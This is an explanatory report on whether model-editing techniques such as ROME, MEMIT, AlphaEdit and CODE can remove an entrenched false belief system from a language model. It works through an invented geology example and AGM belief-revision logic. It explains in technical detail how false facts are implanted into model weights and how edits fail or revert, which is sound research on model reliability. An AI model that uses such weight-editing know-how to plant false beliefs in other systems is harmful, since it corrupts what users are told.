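# Can model editing undo an entrenched, interconnected false belief system?

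## What it would mean to edit a false belief system out of a model

Model editing means changing a trained language model so that it drops or replaces a particular belief while keeping the rest of what it has learned. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, and its knowledge of the world comes from the very large body of text it was trained on. Some of that text was wrong when it was written, and some has since gone out of date. Training a new model for every correction would cost far too much, so researchers look for ways to correct existing ones. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, counted at least 17 papers on the subject in 2023 alone.

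Most work on model editing deals with single facts, which researchers write as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*). They change the object, then check that the model counts one more album and still gives Texas as her birthplace. But many false beliefs belong to a set of claims in which some support others, such as an abandoned scientific theory or a conspiracy theory. If only one claim is corrected, the rest still give reason to believe the false version. Here, a false belief system means such a set, and the question is whether model editing can remove one.

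### A model with an outdated geology

Imagine a model that learned its geology from the losing side of an old dispute. Before the 1960s many geologists held that the continents had always stayed where they are. The invented model agrees with them, and has four false beliefs:

- c: the continents have never moved.
- b: land bridges, now sunk beneath the oceans, once joined the continents.
- s: the Earth shrank as it cooled, and the wrinkling of its crust made the mountains.
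- d: measurements that show the continents drifting are errors.

It also has two true ones:

- f: matching fossils lie on separate continents.
- r: instruments report that the continents are moving.

Four rules say what follows from what:

- b and s imply c. If bridges account for the fossils and shrinking accounts for the mountains, moving continents have nothing left to explain.
- b and d imply c. Bridges account for the fossils, and the direct evidence of motion is only error.
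- c and f imply b. If the continents never moved, the animals must have walked across.
- c and r imply d. If nothing moves, an instrument that reports motion is wrong.

In real geology, these arguments varied in strength. The example treats them as strict, so we can work out exactly what a given deletion achieves.

Suppose an editor deletes b perfectly. The model still holds c, as well as f, which is true and which nobody wants to remove. Someone then asks how the same extinct land animal left bones in both South America and Africa. The model reasons that the continents have never moved, the bones match, and the animal could not have swum an ocean, so land must once have connected the two. The model now has b again, through valid reasoning from beliefs the editor left alone. Deleting b more thoroughly would not help, because the false premise, c, would remain.

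### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it predicts what comes next from the text so far. Facts are not written down anywhere in the model. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text to make the words that actually followed more probable. If enough of the text treats German as Angela Merkel's mother tongue, the model learns to produce "German" when a prompt asks for it.

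Researchers have a reasonably detailed account of what happens in between. Current models pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which processes the information at each word separately. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise earlier work in three stages. Early attention layers gather the parts of a person's name onto its last piece. MLPs then add to that piece various things the model has learned about the person. At the end of the prompt, the model extracts the attribute the question calls for. The MLPs matter most for storage. According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), Geva and colleagues observed that MLPs often work like a table of keys and values, in which a pattern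 in the input triggers an associated output.

The table is a loose comparison, though, as Hochman and colleagues' own experiments show. They took a prompt about Merkel's mother tongue and fed some of the layers internal activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed those layers. In two models of about eight billion weights each, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For most facts, at least one other set of layers could also produce the answer. An edit that disrupts one set may therefore leave another that still produces the old answer. They suggest that successful edits interfere with some necessary step, which need not be where the fact is stored.

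If a model stops mentioning land bridges, that is also weak evidence that the belief has been removed, because it may still be in the weights. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, proved for a much simplified model that a fact can remain in the weights after later training but be inaccessible, if that training covered too few of the forms in which the model first learned its facts.

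### What "belief" means for a model

In this report, a belief is a claim that a model asserts and uses across different questions and tasks. The word implies nothing about consciousness. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly treats knowledge and belief as things one may attribute to language models fairly readily, but asks for more caution over conscious experience. This usage rests on a philosophical position called interpretationism. Daniel Dennett, whom *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, held that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Others prefer a weaker word, though the choice makes no difference to editing. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses "quasi-beliefs", which can explain some of the same things without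 assuming that the model has a mind.

The requirement that a model use the claim matters because models will assert nearly anything in character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to speak as people of the past such as Darwin. It took on the identities in 98% of checks. They then applied a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and scores statements as true or false. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, falsehoods that the character would have accepted moved up by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by them 14% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that probes may track something that correlates with truth, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in text, but the model's behaviour when challenged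 agrees with the probe. Playing a geologist of 1900 is therefore not enough for a model to hold c.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measure what they call belief depth. They test whether a model applies a claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly, whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements. One of the false claims they use is that cakes should be baked at 450°F. A model that believes this should use that temperature when writing software for an oven, and the belief should affect its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs.

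In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether the concept of belief is useful for describing language models. They gave models hundreds of cases in each of three areas (whether a patient has kidney disease, who is lying in a party game, how a social science experiment came out) and asked about each case in 16 ways, some calling for a probability and some for a decision or a bet. Then they checked whether a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, would predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time. It did much worse for weaker models. The underlying questions were yes-or-no questions about particular cases, which are very different from a theory of the Earth, but the results are strong evidence that "belief" is a meaningful term for strong models.

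### Why some researchers doubt that the beliefs are editable

Hase and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Pretraining text has millions of authors who disagree, and a model that predicts all of them might simulate many agents without having a single set of beliefs of its own. An edit would then change the views of some unknown simulated speaker. A model might also resemble a database, which doesn't tend to keep its own entries consistent, so whoever maintains it would be responsible for any contradictions. Finally, a model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8, or by answering with certainty that it is "80% sure", and an editor who adjusts one of these may leave the other unchanged.

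Hase and colleagues' most serious worry is that training may not teach a model to revise its beliefs. Pretraining data does not change while the model learns from it, and the later training that teaches a model to give truthful answers relies on a fixed set of human judgments. Neither requires the model to take in new information and adjust its other beliefs to fit. So it is unclear why a few small adjustments that make "Cowboy Carter" more probable should lead to anything like a rational change of mind. However, they also mention a finding that models in further training sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable.

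Beliefs that shift with the conversation make the case harder still. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found that some conversations led models to abandon or suspend plain truths. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after a user established that they were friends and that friends trust each other. Newer models held out longer. The study also distinguishes how certain a belief is from how central it is, meaning how much else would have to change if it were false. In the geology example, c is central in this sense, however confident the model is in it.

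The simulator and database pictures fit weak models better than strong ones. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest this, as does the finding in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that larger models more often give consistent answers when asked about the same belief in different ways. The worry about revision remains, because a model can have coherent beliefs and still lack any process that keeps them coherent when someone alters its weights. Belief systems are a problem for editing to the extent that models reason. If a model were just a database, nothing would infer b again after it was deleted, and an editor could remove a false theory entry by entry.

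### Editing, unlearning, further training and prompting

Of four terms for changing what a model asserts, model editing and unlearning name aims, and further training and prompting name means. Model editing aims to replace b with another belief, for instance that South America and Africa were once a single landmass. Unlearning aims only to remove the information, and may leave the model with no account of the fossils at all. Further training, or finetuning, continues adjusting the weights on new text. It can serve either aim, but nothing in the procedure confines its effects to one belief. Single-fact editing, the best-known kind of model editing, instead computes a small change to selected weights.

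A correction in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it works only while the text is in context, and the next conversation starts from the old beliefs. Even while it lasts, its effect may be shallow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, supplied false facts this way to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Only about 9% of its answers to simple questions followed the false fact without citing the prompt as the source. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" also appeared in a readout of the model's middle layers. Training the model on documents about ten thousand other invented facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt, raised the 9% to 86%, so training can reduce this weakness.

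Plausibility also seems to matter. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief. All these experiments put falsehoods into prompts, but a true correction given to a model that believes a falsehood might meet the same shallow compliance. The model might report that, according to the user, the continents move, and still reason as if they did not.

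### What would count as success

Four tests apply to any attempt to remove the invented geology.

After the edit, the model should no longer assert the target beliefs b, c, s or d, however the question is phrased. It also should not use them when a task involves them, or return to them when a user argues for them.

Editing out false beliefs also means changing what follows from them. If the continents have never moved, for example, the Atlantic has always been as wide as it is now, whereas a corrected model should have it widening by a few centimetres a year. Researchers call these required changes ripple effects, and they can be hard to specify. Hase and colleagues ask what a model should conclude on learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street. There is no good answer, because too many alternatives are possible. The ripple effects are easier to specify when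 a true theory replaces the false one, because the facts determine what should follow. They are hard to specify again if the false theory is removed without a replacement.

The beliefs must not return. A relapse occurs if the model infers them from what remains, as it did with b, or if later training revives them.

An edit must leave true beliefs intact, and any loss of them is collateral damage. An editor could stop the model from inferring b by deleting f, but the model would then lose a true fact about fossils. Other losses are less obvious. For example, a crude removal of b could also remove the true belief that a land bridge once joined Asia to North America where the Bering Strait now lies.

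### Where the false beliefs came from

A model could have learned the old geology in pretraining, or someone could have added it afterwards, and the same method of removing it may work differently in the two cases.

Models close to the first sort now exist. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, pretrained a model of 7 billion weights on English text from 1700 to 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, did the same at 13 billion weights with text from before 1931. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912 and most geologists rejected it for decades, so the training text presumably assumes fixed continents throughout, in travel books and school primers as much as in geology. The separation from modern knowledge is imperfect, as Levine and colleagues found that their model contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency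 and some details of the Second World War. Both groups checked their models against dated historical events, but how such a model would respond to a correction about the continents is an open question.

Researchers studying how to remove a false belief more often train it into an ordinary modern model first, because then they know exactly what they put in. Hase and colleagues warn that the results may depend too much on how the error got there. They also cite earlier evidence that inserting a falsehood into a model is easier than correcting a mistake it already makes. Slocum and colleagues found that the beliefs they implanted against basic world knowledge were fragile and were represented differently inside the model from things it had learned through ordinary training. A modern model with an implanted belief in fixed continents has also read a great deal about plate tectonics. Much of that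 is probably still in its weights, so removing the implant might do little more than uncover it. A model from 1913 would have no such knowledge, so the editor would have to supply the true theory as well as remove the false one.

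## How single-fact editing changes a model's weights

Most methods for editing a single fact treat a layer of the model as a table that looks up the properties of a subject, and they change what one entry returns. They are called locate-then-edit methods because they first find the layers that supply the fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) set the pattern with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their results are dated, since they come from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion weights, but the formula is still in use, and later methods in the family mostly add terms to it.

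### Finding the layer

To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity as it answered "Seattle". They then ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject's name, which tended to make the answer wrong. They repeated this noisy run many times, restoring the original activity at a different combination of word fragment and layer each time, to see which restorations brought back the correct answer.

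Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last fragment of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs in the middle layers accounted for most of this recovery, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. ROME therefore edits one middle-layer MLP at the last fragment of the subject's name. Hochman and colleagues' experiments showed that this is not necessarily the only place that can supply the fact.

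### The key, the value and the update

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first turns the activity at a word into a long list of numbers, and the second, W, turns that list into the MLP's output. ROME treats the list as a key and the output as the value stored under it. An edit takes three steps.

First, the editor computes a key k for the subject. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name and averages the inputs to W at the name's last token.

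Next, an optimiser searches for the new value v while the model's weights stay fixed. This value is an MLP output that, at that point, would make the model complete the prompt with the new object ("Paris" for the Space Needle, say). The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the subject as the same kind of thing.

The last step changes W so that k returns v:

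W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the matrix before the edit and W' the matrix after it.
- v − Wk is the difference between the output the editor wants and the one the layer gives now. Call it the shift.
- C (a matrix, unrelated to the belief c) equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys the layer already handles. Nobody can list them all, so the editor estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.
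- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is therefore a single number, and Λ is the shift divided by it.

A column times a row gives a rank-one matrix, hence the method's name. Multiplying W' by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is exactly v. Of all the matrices that map k to v, W' changes the outputs for the sampled keys least, measured by the sum of squared changes.

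The formula also gives the change in the layer's output for any other key q, which is the same shift multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk.

### What the change reaches

Suppose an editor wants to correct b, the belief in sunken land bridges, by changing the model's answer to "What once joined South America and Africa?" from "a land bridge" to "a single landmass". Let each key have two numbers instead of thousands, let C be the identity matrix (so that C⁻¹k is k), and let k be (1, 0). Before the edit, the layer returns (1, 2) for k. The optimiser's target is (4, 1), so the shift is (3, −1). Because k is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, each key's share of the shift is its first number. These values and the other keys in the table are invented.

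| Subject | Key | Share of the shift | Change in output | What ought to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South America and Africa | (1, 0) | 1 | (3, −1) | The belief changes |
| Alaska and Siberia | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1.8, −0.6) | Nothing, as a land bridge really did join them |
| The Atlantic | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | The ocean now has to have widened |

The edit spreads to other facts according to how similar their keys are to the edited fact's key, which is a poor guide to which facts depend on the edited one. Alaska and Siberia get 0.6 of the change, though it has nothing to do with them, because the model represents them similarly to the edited pair of landmasses. The Atlantic gets none of the change, even though its history must be different if the continents were once a single landmass.

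A real C changes each key's share of the shift, but the principle is the same. Suppose the stored keys weigh four times as heavily in the second direction as in the first, so that C has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, and the subject's key is (0.6, 0.8). A key of (0, 1) then receives 0.38 of the shift, instead of the 0.8 it would receive if C were the identity, and a key of (1, 0) receives 1.15 instead of 0.6. C reduces the edit's effect in directions where the stored keys weigh heavily, but it contains no information about which beliefs imply which.

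An edit may sometimes affect logically related subjects because they happen to have similar keys. A model that reasons in writing may also state the new fact and draw a conclusion from it. But the update itself does not ensure either effect.

The edits worked very well by the standards of 2022. Meng and colleagues tested them on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they built for the purpose. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the right answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edit.

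After Meng and colleagues edited Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model also wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. One might guess these things about a famous doctor, but neither follows from the edit. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that an edited model will make up plausible new facts. They also found that an edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. They did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. In the geology example, false belief b fits their format of subject, relation and object fairly well, but d hardly fits at all because it dismisses a whole class of measurements as error.

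### Many facts at once

If edits don't spread to the right places, an editor could try to list every belief that has to change and write them all in together. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, makes this possible. Its update for one layer is

W' = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here the columns of K₁ are the keys of all the new facts, and the columns of R are their shifts. C₀ is an average over sampled keys, as in ROME, multiplied by a number (typically 15,000) that sets how heavily the old associations are weighted relative to the new ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8 in turn, and each supplies a roughly equal part.

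*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the total squared error over new and old facts together. In the toy case, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT would give k only half of the shift. This compromise lets it handle large batches. After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new object 98.9% of the time, compared with 50.2% after ROME made the same edits one at a time.

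However, MEMIT cannot find the beliefs that belong on the list, and its check for contradictions catches only requests that give different objects for the same subject and relation. The algorithm would accept a batch stating both that the continents move and that the Atlantic has always been as wide as it is now.

### Shielding what the model already holds

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed AlphaEdit to stop edits from disturbing other knowledge. They take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀ and work out which directions those keys hardly use. A projection matrix P then removes every other direction from the update. If Δ is the change to the weights, this gives

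(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so every sampled key returns exactly what it returned before. In the toy case, if the sampled keys all lie along (0, 1), P deletes the second number of any key. The Atlantic is then perfectly safe from every edit.

The guarantee holds only approximately. In a real model, the keys rarely leave a direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys use it, is below 0.01. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how far AlphaEdit disturbs stored knowledge in Llama 3 8B and found that the disturbance grew as edits accumulated, often exceeding the disturbance from MEMIT. The projection also weakens an edit whose own key lies largely in directions that the stored keys already use, according to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026). In the toy case, if a subject's key is (0.6, 0.8),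 the projection keeps only the 0.6 component.

AlphaEdit nevertheless did much better than its predecessors in the 2024 tests. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the original one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT.

AlphaEdit's protection covers false beliefs as well as true ones. K₀ contains only keys, and AlphaEdit preserves whatever outputs the model currently produces for them. If the model wrongly holds that the Atlantic has never widened, and the Atlantic is in the sample, then the better the method works, the more likely that belief is to survive the correction of b. An editor can avoid this only by making the false belief another target, which again requires knowing in advance everything that has to change.

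### Trained editors, memories and prompts

MEND trains a second network to produce the weight change instead of computing it from a formula. This network takes the gradient for the new fact (the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights) and turns it into a more targeted update. In the 2022 comparison by Meng and colleagues, MEND did well with one edit, declined quickly from six edits onward, and lost all effect before reaching a thousand.

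Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC sends questions about edited facts through a separate set of parameters, GRACE keeps its edits in a codebook, and WISE adds a second memory and routes each question to one memory or the other. In-context editing only puts the new fact in the prompt, and has the weaknesses that Sutradhar and Roger found. All of these methods keep the old belief by design, and a question that the router fails to connect with the edit gets the old answer. For example, a router might not connect a question about the width of the Atlantic with an edit about what joined South America and Africa, because the two don't look much alike.

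### Evidence that edits rely on shortcuts

An edited model might produce the new answer without having learned the new fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that this usually happens. They compare editing to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a little meaningless noise makes the classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Both methods look for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, whether or not the change makes sense.

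They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit among them, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each method made 2,000 edits from each of four standard datasets. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The usual test is whether the model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". Liu and colleagues added two more. They asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where "English" is now wrong, and they asked whether the statement that it is English is true or false. These are the results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3:

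| Dataset | New answer to the ordinary prompt | New answer to the negated prompt (should be low) | Calls the new fact true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 70.9% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 65.8% |

The other methods did about as badly on negation. On Qwen, the true-or-false test was even harder, and AlphaEdit scored 31.2% on it, down from 86.0% on the ordinary Multi-CounterFact prompts. Liu and colleagues also tried editing in negated facts, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English." Given the ordinary prompt afterward, Llama 3 still produced the edited word in 83.0% of the Multi-CounterFact cases.

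How the update works explains much of this. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activity at "Darrieux", and therefore the key, is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edited layer then returns the same v. The "not" can affect only later steps, but the optimiser chose v to make "English" likely, using no prompts about Darrieux to which "English" was the wrong answer.

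The evidence is less uniform than Liu and colleagues suggest. They write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but on Wiki-Counterfact the edited Llama 3 gave the new answer to only 4 to 8% of negated prompts, whichever method they used. With AlphaEdit, the model also did as well on that dataset's true-or-false questions as on the ordinary ones. They don't explain this exception. They also report no negation scores for unedited models. "Is not English" is a natural thing to write about a Frenchwoman, so some of the new answers to negated prompts may have nothing to do with the edit. The true-or-false results don't have this problem and are the stronger evidence that many edits change an answer without changing a belief.

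In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view by examining the weights of edited models. They trained a single mask, a list of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero, to undo as many of 3,000 separate ROME edits as possible. No single mask could bring the facts back if each edit had overwritten its own fact. In GPT-2 XL, a mask covering 10% of the matrix made the model prefer the original answer again for 83% of these edits and 82% of edits not used in training. Across three models edited with ROME and MEMIT, the figure for new edits ranged from 68 to 82%. The new edits involved the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask may partly reflect which answers are common. But it can't have supplied facts about subjects absent from its training, and the model's top answer usually matched the original exactly.

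They propose that the edited layer's output overwhelms the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as normal. Attention in later layers then focused on this signal, while the later MLPs still processed the original fact much as before. ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38% when the mask was in place during editing, so the method seems to depend on this effect. Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, but their results suggest that a model edited with ROME or MEMIT still has its belief in land bridges and only fails to retrieve it.

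### Giving the model a reason for the change

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, try to avoid superficial edits by teaching the model why the fact changed. They start from a failure they call self-refutation. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome answers "Rome", then corrects itself to "Paris". To provoke this, they offered the model both answers and asked it to describe the subject before choosing. Across these probes and direct questions, Llama 3.1 8B refuted itself in nearly 30% of cases after being edited with AlphaEdit.

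They also put the new answer at the start of an unedited model's reply and let the model continue. Qwen2.5 7B went on to contradict the answer 95.6% of the time, which they take as proof that inserting isolated facts is flawed in principle. That seems too strong. Contradicting the answer was consistent with the unedited model's existing belief that the tower was in Paris, so the result is only weak evidence about models whose beliefs an edit has changed. The more informative result is that the rate dropped to 6.6% when the prompt included a story in which a diplomatic agreement led to the tower being dismantled and moved.

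Their method, CODE, trains the effect of such a story into the weights. A copy of the original model sees the story and reasons to the new answer. A second copy first learns from the best of this reasoning. It then answers without the story, while training pulls its word probabilities towards those of the first copy. In one set of tests, self-refutation fell to 6.5% on Llama 3.1 and 5.8% on Qwen2.5, against about 30% for AlphaEdit on both. The same training without the story left the rates at 22.7% and 54.4%. CODE also did far better on questions that combine the new fact with others. But it is a form of further training, so it is slower than a computed update. A single edit took over nine minutes on one graphics card, or just under one minute per edit in a batch of 90. Li and colleagues' main experiments did not include negated prompts, so whether CODE passes Liu and colleagues' test is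 unknown.

The stories in these experiments describe a change in the world, such as the tower moving from Paris to Rome. The model can keep the old belief as history because it was true at the time. Correcting the geology model is different because b was never true. A story that explains this would have to cover what misled the geologists and what the fossils really show. That would mean going through the beliefs that support b, which CODE, like the other methods, leaves to whoever writes the edit.

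## What AGM belief revision says must go when a belief is given up

Removing b, the belief in sunken land bridges, from the geology model requires deciding which other beliefs should go with it. Philosophers and logicians were working on this problem decades before anyone edited a language model. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) set out what became the standard theory, called AGM after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied a similar difficulty in legal codes, where repealing a rule achieves little if the remaining rules still imply it. AGM describes how an ideal reasoner would change its mind. It shows what a deletion has to include and where logic leaves the choice open, though it doesn't provide a way to change a model's weights.

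The theory concerns finding out that one was wrong. Logicians call learning that the world has changed "updating" and treat it separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* illustrates the difference with someone who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. She should conclude that there is no magazine if she hears that there is a book, but not if she hears that somebody has since put a book there. If the Eiffel Tower were moved to Rome, beliefs about its location would need updating, whereas correcting b calls for revision.

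### Belief sets and three ways to change them

AGM represents beliefs as sentences and collects them in a belief set K (unrelated to the matrix of keys in the editing formulas). Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows logically from a set of sentences A. A belief set is any K for which K = Cn(K), so it contains all its own consequences, however trivial. The geology model's belief set contains b, c, s, d, f and r, but also "either the continents have never moved or Wegener was Danish". The example's four rules count here as part of the logic, so they are always available and can't be given up.

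Three operations change K. Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and everything that then follows, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p without adding its negation, which is the goal of unlearning. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever contradicts it, which is the goal of model editing.

Only expansion can be defined in purely logical terms. *Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) illustrates why with a database of four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is in Europe. The bird turns out to be black. At least one entry must be wrong, but logic doesn't determine which. Giving up the first entry leaves another choice, because "all European swans except this one are white" could still stay. Similarly, a model that gives up c might keep the belief that every continent except Africa has always stayed where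 it is, which followed from c and is also false.

Alchourrón and colleagues therefore proposed conditions that any reasonable contraction or revision should meet. Their guiding idea, which Gärdenfors calls informational economy, is that information is valuable and nobody should lose more of it than necessary. Contraction has six basic postulates:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
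| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K ÷ p | p is gone, unless it is a logical truth. |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | Nothing new comes in. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | If p was not there, nothing changes. |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ p = K ÷ q | The wording of p makes no difference. |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Putting p back restores everything. |

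Closure requires the result to contain all its own consequences, and Success requires that it not contain p, so the remaining beliefs cannot imply p. By this standard, deleting b while leaving c and f in place is not a contraction.

Two supplementary postulates cover giving up a conjunction, "p and q". First, the reasoner must keep any belief that would be kept when giving up p alone and also when giving up q alone. Second, if giving up "p and q" removes p, it must also remove every belief that giving up p alone would remove.

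### Revision as removal followed by addition

Revision needs no separate machinery. To accept p, a reasoner first gives up its negation, ¬p, and then adds p:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

This is called the Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi. To teach the geology model that the continents move (¬c), an editor would first contract by c, which means removing enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply c, and only then add ¬c. Single-fact editing does something like the second step alone, and leaves the beliefs that support c in place.

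Revision has its own six basic postulates. Closure and Extensionality are as before, and the others are these:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The reasoner accepts p. |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | The result contains no contradiction, unless p is one. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Nothing comes in beyond p and what follows from p and K. |
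| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing, the reasoner just adds it. |

Inclusion and Vacuity do not constrain the revision when the new information p contradicts an old belief. Vacuity does not apply in that case. Inclusion rules nothing out, because K + p is inconsistent and in classical logic an inconsistent belief set contains every sentence. *Belief revision and rational inference* (Freund and Lehmann, 1994) lists this among the weaknesses of the postulates, because they do not seem to require a reasoner to keep as much as possible when it has to give something up.

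Gärdenfors' account shows that the six postulates still allow a wide range of contractions. The largest subsets of K that do not imply p are called remainders. Every contraction that satisfies the postulates amounts to choosing some of the remainders and keeping only what they have in common, a procedure called partial meet contraction. If a reasoner keeps just one remainder and then adds the new belief, it ends up with a settled opinion on every question that its language can express. If it keeps only what all the remainders share, it ends up believing only the new belief and its consequences, so a model that learned that the continents move and forgot everything else it knew would still satisfy the postulates.

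### Which beliefs support c

Belief sets also treat every consequence as an independent belief. Many logicians prefer a belief base, a set of sentences that the reasoner holds independently. The reasoner's other beliefs follow from the base and are lost when the base no longer implies them. Let the geology model's base be {b, c, s, d, f, r}.

Sven Ove Hansson's kernel contraction works directly on a belief base. A kernel of p is a set of held beliefs that together imply p, but no longer do if any one of them is removed. To give up p, the reasoner removes at least one belief from every kernel of p. A rule called an incision function picks which beliefs to remove.

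The belief c has three kernels: {c}, {b, s} and {b, d}. Giving up c therefore requires removing c itself and either b, which breaks both of the other kernels, or both s and d. The table lists the kernels of all four false beliefs and every way of cutting them that removes nothing unnecessary.

| To give up | Kernels | Remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | {c}, {b, s}, {b, d} | c, b | s, d, f, r |
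| | | c, s, d | b, f, r |
| b | {b}, {c, f} | b, c | s, d, f, r |
| | | b, f | c, s, d, r |
| d | {d}, {c, r}, {b, s, r} | d, r | b, c, s, f |
| | | d, c, b | s, f, r |
| | | d, c, s | b, f, r |
| s | {s} | s | b, c, d, f, r |

None of these cuts removes all four false beliefs. The smaller of the two cuts for c leaves the model believing that the Earth shrank and that the measurements of drift are errors. Giving up b may also remove f, the true belief about the fossils, and then the other three false beliefs remain. The result is worse for d, because the cut that removes the fewest beliefs stops the model from dismissing the measurements by removing its belief that any exist, and b, c and s remain.

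Suppose the editor follows the Levi identity, giving up c by the smaller cut and then adding ¬c. The model still has s, and b and s together would imply c, so it follows that there were no land bridges. But the model also still has d. It therefore believes that the continents move and that every measurement of their movement is mistaken, which is odd but consistent under the four rules. The larger cut does better because it leaves only one of the four false beliefs. It keeps b, and b and ¬c together imply that the Earth did not shrink and that the measurements are sound. Minimal change does not distinguish true beliefs from false ones, so applying it to one belief in a false system protects the rest of the system.

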